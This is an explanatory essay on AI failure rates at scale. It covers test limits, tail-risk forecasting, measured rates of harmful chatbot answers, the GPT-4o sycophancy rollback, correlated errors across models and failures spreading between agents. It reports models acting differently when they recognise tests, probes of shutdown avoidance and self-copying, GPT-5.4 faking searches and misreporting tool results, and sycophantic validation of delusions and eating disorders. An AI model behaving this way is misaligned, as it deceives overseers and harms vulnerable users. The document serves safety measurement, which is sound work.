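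The wording of another panel question led to a reporting error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after a critic objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% was the experts' average prediction of the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

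In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Capability forecasts like this are only a loose guide to how much people will use AI, because a model can improve much faster than offices change how they work.

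For growth in the number of digital minds, there is a smaller survey. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts had to assume that the first such system would appear by 2040 and would be based on machine learning. They then estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match a given number of humans in "welfare capacity", meaning how much they could be benefited or harmed:

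| Humans matched | Median | Mean, without "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few experts expected growth to take centuries. The medians suggest going from a million to a billion in three years, which would require tenfold growth a year, about twice as fast as the recent growth in capacity to run agents. Experts who expected fast growth pointed out that a company could run many copies at once on the chips it had used for training. Others thought that weak demand, bans or energy shortages might slow growth.

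These figures don't translate directly into a number of systems, since one digital mind might have the welfare capacity of many people. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. One participant noted that assuming a first digital mind by 2040 favours forecasts of fast growth, because digital minds that arrive that soon are probably easy to make.

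## Rare failures multiplied by billions of uses

A simple formula gives the number of failures to expect from a widely used system:

expected failures = users × uses per user × failure rate

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each have ten conversations a week, they have 12 billion in total, and a failure that occurs once in a million conversations happens 12,000 times a week. We assume the figure of ten, but it is plausible because each user sent an average of about 25 prompts a week in mid-2025.

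| Failure rate per conversation | Failures a week, 1.2 billion users | Failures a week, 2.6 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 million | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 120 | 260 |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 1 | about 3 |

The last column uses OpenAI's forecast for 2030. If it comes true, OpenAI will have to cut each failure rate by more than half to keep the number of failures where it is now. IDC forecasts that agents will take 217 billion actions a day in 2029. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million actions would happen 217,000 times a day.

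These are averages. The chance of at least one failure in n uses, at a rate of p, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A million uses at a rate of one in a million produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. With 12 billion uses at the same rate, it is practically 100%. This formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model often fail together. When they do, the average stays the same, but the failures come in bursts.

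### Why testing before release misses rare failures

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3.6 million failures a week in the ChatGPT example. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to 12,000 failures a week would take 3 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a week would take 36 billion, as many conversations as ChatGPT's users have in three weeks.

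Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use, and models can often distinguish the two. In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in real use.

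Asking each question only once also hides failures, because models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

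OpenAI now tries to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted the bad answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the resulting forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

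Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while pretending to search, at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, but they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

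Sample size also limits what replaying conversations can detect. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations. This limit is nearly seven times 3/n because they assumed auditors would need ten examples to notice a new pattern and allowed for up to ten new patterns. At 12 billion conversations a week, misbehaviour just below the limit would occur about 340,000 times a week.

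### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Developers can learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict the worst result among many more queries. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, works in five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive after release.
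2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score.
4. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction S of the queries scored at least that high. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

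The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a factor of 0.75, and the forecast keeps shrinking it at that rate:

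| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures and have no hint of how bad the worst query in a million might be.

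Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

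They also tested whether different system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For the worst system prompt, the forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently in a real task.

A line fitted to only ten points can change a lot from one sample to another. Real use also requires extending it much further than these tests did: they covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 queries to 12 billion is a 12-million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues assumed that future queries would resemble the sample, but real attackers change their approach when one fails.

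A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), shows that the straight line itself can be wrong, because several common distributions, including the bell curve, don't produce one. On a set of natural prompts, the highest scores after release were above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low for the scores that mattered most.

The second step is also expensive, because estimating a probability of one in a million by brute force takes millions of answers per query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect its harmful answers, and give each one a weight:

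weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the real model to write a given answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaging these counts over all the answers gives the real model's failure rate with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

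They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the worst paraphrase. A test set with one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the danger. Their method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small models answering single questions without a reasoning stage.

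Other researchers don't use an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the real model but devote more of their sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a failure into a chain of more likely steps. If a failure takes three steps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance once the previous one has happened, the failure has a 1 in a billion chance, but researchers can measure each step separately.

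All these methods depend on starting with the right inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that there are too many possible inputs for any search to rule out catastrophic behaviour. The centre wants methods that estimate the probability of such behaviour without having to find an input that causes it.

### Rates measured in real use

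After release, companies can measure failures directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October 2025 announcement, estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. In the table, the number of people applies the same rates to today's 1.2 billion weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week at 1.2 billion users |
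|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added.

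The announcement doesn't give the number of conversations OpenAI analysed or its classifier's error rate. For signs this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If 7 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 10 false alarms for every 7 real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

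The first two rows describe people's state when they used ChatGPT, so they would include someone who was already suicidal and got good help. Emotional attachment is harder to classify because the conversations themselves can contribute to it. Measuring harm from the model requires looking at its answers. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these areas, but it didn't say how many remained. Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

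Williams and colleagues later published rates for the answers themselves, from a sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They counted unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, answers that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and answers that encouraged harmful dependence on the model:

| Area | Messages with signs of distress, per 100,000 (October 2025) | Bad answers, per 100,000 (March 2026) |
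|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 10 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 |

The two columns come from different models, periods and groups of users, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of distressed people who got a bad answer. For emotional reliance, for example, there were more bad answers than messages with signs of attachment, which can happen because a model can encourage dependence in someone who shows no sign of it yet.

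If these rates had applied to all 2.5 billion prompts that people sent each day in mid-2025, the models would have given about 90,000 unsafe answers on self-harm a day, 130,000 that reinforced delusions and 800,000 that encouraged dependence. The real numbers could be quite different, because the sample covered only the slower "Thinking" models, left out business customers, and included only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

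Failure rates can rise from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers on self-harm fell from 5.1 to 3.7 per 100,000, but answers that encouraged dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1. OpenAI's replay method had predicted a rate of 10.6 for answers that encouraged dependence.

Some alignment failures are not rare. In about 1 in 310 answers, GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated that it wasn't. In about 1 in 480, it misstated or invented the results of a tool, three times the rate of GPT-5.2. Most of these answers probably did little damage, but at 2.5 billion answers a day, these rates would produce about 8 million failures of the first kind and 5 million of the second daily.

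*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

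Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as a factor that may make harm more likely, not as harm in itself. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they estimate that 76,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users.

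The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, the user had done something at Claude's suggestion, such as sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day. Both rates may be too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and tell it.

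The classifier's accuracy is a bigger concern for the severe ratings. Its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that figure counts rating a moderate conversation severe as a success. For distorted beliefs, the classifier seems to have rated about five conversations moderate for every one it rated severe. If it wrongly rated one moderate conversation severe for every ten it rated moderate, about half of its severe ratings would be mistakes. The filter, by contrast, causes an undercount because it discards about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

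Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. They also found that users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That could make the problem worse over time, because developers train models partly on what users like.

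### Whether AI is safer than what it replaces

Large totals of AI failures can mislead if nobody compares them with what would have happened without AI. Driverless cars are a good example because crash statistics for human drivers already exist. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and been in about 180 crashes that injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so the robotaxis had 82% fewer.

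The useful number is therefore the difference between two rates:

change in harm = uses × (new failure rate − old failure rate)

The robotaxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so each additional million miles they drive in place of humans prevents about three crashes. If the robotaxis had driven twice as far, they would have been in about 360 injury crashes, but the roads would still have been safer than if humans had driven those miles.

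This works only if the new use replaces the old one. Some people take a robotaxi when they would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, and those trips only add crashes. At these rates, total crashes fall if at least 18% of robotaxi miles (0.67 ÷ 3.77) replace human driving.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government and that anyone can check. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, so Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, also supports this finding. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

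The comparison has limits even for cars. The human rate excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. By the 3/n rule, a type of disaster that had never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles.

Nobody knows the failure rate of what people relied on before chatbots. A suicidal person who writes to ChatGPT at night might otherwise have called a crisis line, searched the web, talked to a friend or told no one. People who got help they would not have looked for elsewhere could far outnumber those who got bad answers, but some of those who got bad answers could have been safer with a friend. Measuring the overall effect would require following similar people with and without access to a chatbot, because a count of bad answers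 doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

Some harms have no pre-AI rate to subtract. People have always had friends who flatter them, but few friends would spend 50 messages in a row confirming someone's belief that intelligence agencies are following them, as Claude did in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe. More use can only increase a harm that is entirely new, though the same system may reduce other harms.

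A good average record is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose one conversation in 100 billion helped someone kill thousands of people. At 12 billion conversations a week, that would happen about six times a year, and a developer would need 300 billion tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Until the first attack, the system's record would look excellent. A single car crash rarely kills more than a few people, a natural limit that chatbots lack. That limit would be less reassuring if a flaw in shared software made many cars crash on the same day.

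## Failures shared by every copy of a model

Copies of one model tend to fail together because they share weights, instructions and updates. If a certain kind of request triggers a flaw in the weights, anyone who sends one will probably get a similar bad answer. Companies also put the same system prompt at the start of every conversation, and one badly worded sentence in it can change millions of answers within hours. An update can change the behaviour of a whole service in a day. A million human advisers would make mistakes too, but they wouldn't all start making the same mistake at the same time.

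Copies of a model that share the same weights don't usually all fail at the same time, because people ask them about different things. A flaw that affects questions about drug doses, for example, doesn't affect someone who wants a recipe. Failures cluster when many people send similar requests at once, as they might after an earthquake, or when the developer changes something for every user.

### The correlation formula

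Suppose N people use a system, and each has a probability p of experiencing a failure on a given day. The correlation ρ is 0 if one person's failure has nothing to do with anyone else's, and 1 if everyone fails together or not at all. The variance of the number of failures is:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance if failures are independent. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) pairs of users, counting each pair in both orders. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical day is from the average.

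With a million users and a failure rate of 0.001, the average is 1,000 failures a day whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation changes enormously:

| Correlation ρ | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

If ρ is 0, nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. If ρ is 0.01, one possible pattern is ten days with no failures and an eleventh with about 11,000. A support team that can handle 1,000 cases a day would cope with the first pattern but be overwhelmed by the second.

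Adding users makes the daily number of failures more predictable if failures are independent, but not if they are correlated. If 1.2 billion users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure on a given day, the average is 1.2 million failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 1,100, or less than 0.1% of the average. If the correlation between any two users' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation is 3.8 million, more than three times the average.

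Correlation also makes a good record less informative. If the correlation between any two users' failures is ρ, N users provide about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent users. When ρ is 0.01, a million users are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, so a single day with few failures is weak evidence about the long-run failure rate. The value of 0.01 is illustrative, and the real value would differ between kinds of failure.

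### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. OpenAI trains its models with multiple reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

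The new version did more than pay compliments. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all of them. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It didn't publish an estimate of how many people received harmful answers.

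The problem got through several layers of testing. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it. A slower release might not have helped much if OpenAI had kept using the same measures, because a flattering model scores well on whether people like it.

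OpenAI then monitored use for two days, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because moving everyone at once could have caused new faults. The whole episode lasted about five days, though retiring GPT-4o altogether later proved much harder than undoing one update. Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking one.

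### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

A bad update at OpenAI doesn't change Gemini or Claude, so spreading users over several companies should limit the damage. How much this helps depends on how often the companies' models make the same mistakes.

Researchers were worrying about this before ChatGPT existed. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse hires overall if they all rank applicants with the same algorithm, even one that is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Once the first firm hires the top candidate, the second has to take the next name on the same list, when evaluating the applicants independently might have found someone better. In *Picking on the same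 person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, fail the same people.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on more than 350 language models by counting how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one multiple-choice test, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another test, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because test writers include tempting wrong answers that would attract humans as well.

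When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. One pair, from Google and the start-up Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A customer who used one of these models as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing.

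The same study simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. If all the firms relied on one model's ranking, it would be 75%. Some rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so these shares don't measure mistakes alone. Applicants can even benefit on average when firms share one ranking, according to earlier work by Peng and Garg that Kim and colleagues summarise. Firms still hire about as many people, and applicants who get offers have more to choose from.

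Shared errors are especially awkward when companies use one model to check another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The effective-number formula then gives:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges

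At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority view. But Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

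With two checkers, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. If both shares are 20% and ρ is 0, both checkers accept 4% of false claims. If ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both shares to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found something similar in 15 open models. It used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Choosing a checker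 because it comes from another company is therefore a weak safeguard, and the checker's accuracy deserves more attention.

Diversity helps more when someone selects for it directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression to compare the answers 38 models gave to open-ended prompts. Two answers with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Models whose answers shared less structure were also less likely to choose the same wrong answer on unrelated tests. The link was modest, but it held for all ten groups of tests, after accounting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. When groups of five models chosen for sharing less structure voted, the majority gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other equally capable groups.

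*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Those figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias about the questions.

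Similar models may also give similar answers when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. Similarity in meaning between different models' responses averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random from the whole collection.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. They also ran a new test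 of 15 models and found that 80.5% of metaphors about time included a river. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who might often choose a river too.

None of these correlations can be used directly as ρ in the formula for users, because they compare two models answering the same question, whereas ρ compares users who mostly ask different things. Different companies' models will probably fail together when many people ask the same question, or when an attacker finds a request that works on several of them, but they are much less likely to receive a bad update in the same week.

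### How few services most people use

Most people use one of a few services. ChatGPT had 45.3% of the chatbot app market in January 2026 and Gemini had 25.2%, according to the Apptopia data described earlier. In the Ipsos survey that March, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI accounted for about five-sixths of the services that Americans said they had used in the past week. The models behind these services are even more concentrated, because Copilot runs partly on OpenAI's models. Agents also depend on a few models, with nearly all of the 30 in the AI Agent Index relying on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

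A simple measure of concentration is the chance that two randomly chosen users are on the same service, which equals the sum of the squared market shares. Based on Apptopia's figures, this chance was about 30% in January 2026, roughly what it would be if three or four services had equal shares. It was about 50% a year earlier, when ChatGPT had 69.1% of the market. App use has become less concentrated, mostly because Gemini has grown.

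This measure shows how much competition reduces the bursts. Suppose failures have a correlation of 0.01 among users of the same service and 0 between services. The average correlation across the market is then 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, and the standard deviation for a million users falls from 3,200 to about 1,700. If failures are half as correlated between services as within them, the standard deviation is about 2,500. Reducing it to 320 would take 100 equally sized services with uncorrelated failures.

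Market shares only roughly indicate how many people use the same model weights. ChatGPT runs several models at once, so two of its users may be talking to different ones. Apps with different names may also run on the same model.

### Fixing a flaw once for everyone

One advantage of a shared system is that researchers can study it once and its developer can correct it everywhere. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reached ChatGPT's users overnight. If 100 smaller companies had each made the same mistake, each would have had to notice and fix it separately, probably with fewer staff. OpenAI's many users may also have helped it spot the problem within two days, since a small service would have received far fewer complaints.

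This argument is strongest for harms that people notice quickly and can undo. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. A fix the next day would be too late for a failure that could kill thousands of people in an afternoon.

Ordinary software involves the same trade-off. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites, and it had contained two flaws for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several related bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so the maintainers didn't fix them. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to help turn the two flaws into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell.

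If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, one flaw could leave incomplete data behind. PHP could later treat that data as complete, which corrupted its memory. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on the server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

On 21 October the PHP project released fixes for both flaws in four versions of the language. The same fixes worked for every site on those versions, but somebody had to install them on each server. Many servers were running outdated versions, and attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Attempts became widespread soon after the release. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,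 but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of successful attacks, and Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely escaped one.

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins alone can't settle this, because either a successful response or an exaggerated threat would explain it.

The episode also shows how the advantage of a shared system can fail. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years. Millions of sites relied on that team's judgment that the bug could wait. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first repair was incomplete, so PHP had to issue another in November, along with fixes for other critical flaws. Every site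 that had installed the first repair needed the second.

AI companies can distribute a correction more easily than the PHP project can, because chatbots such as ChatGPT run on servers the companies control. But making the correction is harder. PHP's maintainers could find the faulty code and rewrite it, but a model's behavior depends on billions of weights, and retraining to remove one unwanted behavior can create others. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by restoring an older version, which worked because the update had introduced the flaw. If the flaw had been in every earlier version, like the ones in PHP, OpenAI would have had no good version to restore.

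Anyone who runs a downloadable model has to update their own copy, much as website operators have to update PHP. DeepSeek could publish corrected weights for V4 Pro, but every company that runs the model on its own machines would have to install them.

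## Failures that spread between interacting agents

Copies of one model can fail together without communicating, because they share weights. Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. One agent's faulty code, false claim or forbidden shortcut ends up in the files and messages that other agents read, and some of them repeat it. Interaction between agents will probably become much more common. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents could plausibly interact with one another more than people interact with agents or with each other.

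The number of possible pairs among N agents is:

N(N − 1) / 2

256 agents have 32,640 possible pairs, and 512 agents have 130,816, about four times as many. Most agents have contact with far fewer than all the others. If each of 256 agents sees the work of six others, there are only 768 links, about 2% of the possible pairs, and doubling the number of agents only doubles the number of links. But a shared file or message board comes close to linking every pair, because all the agents can read what any one of them writes.

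### When a failure keeps spreading

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for agents is:

R = agents that each affected agent reaches × chance that each of them adopts the failure

Starting from one affected agent, the average number affected after 20 steps depends heavily on whether R is above or below 1:

| R | Newly affected in step 20 | Total affected |
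|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2.1 million |

How far a failure spreads depends on R, the average number of other agents that each affected agent passes it to. When R is below 1, the failure dies out after affecting an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents. When R is above 1, it can keep growing until few unaffected agents are left. For example, if one contact in ten adopts the failure, R is 0.9 when each agent reaches nine others and 1.1 when it reaches eleven. A company could therefore cross the threshold by slightly expanding a shared workspace, without changing its model.

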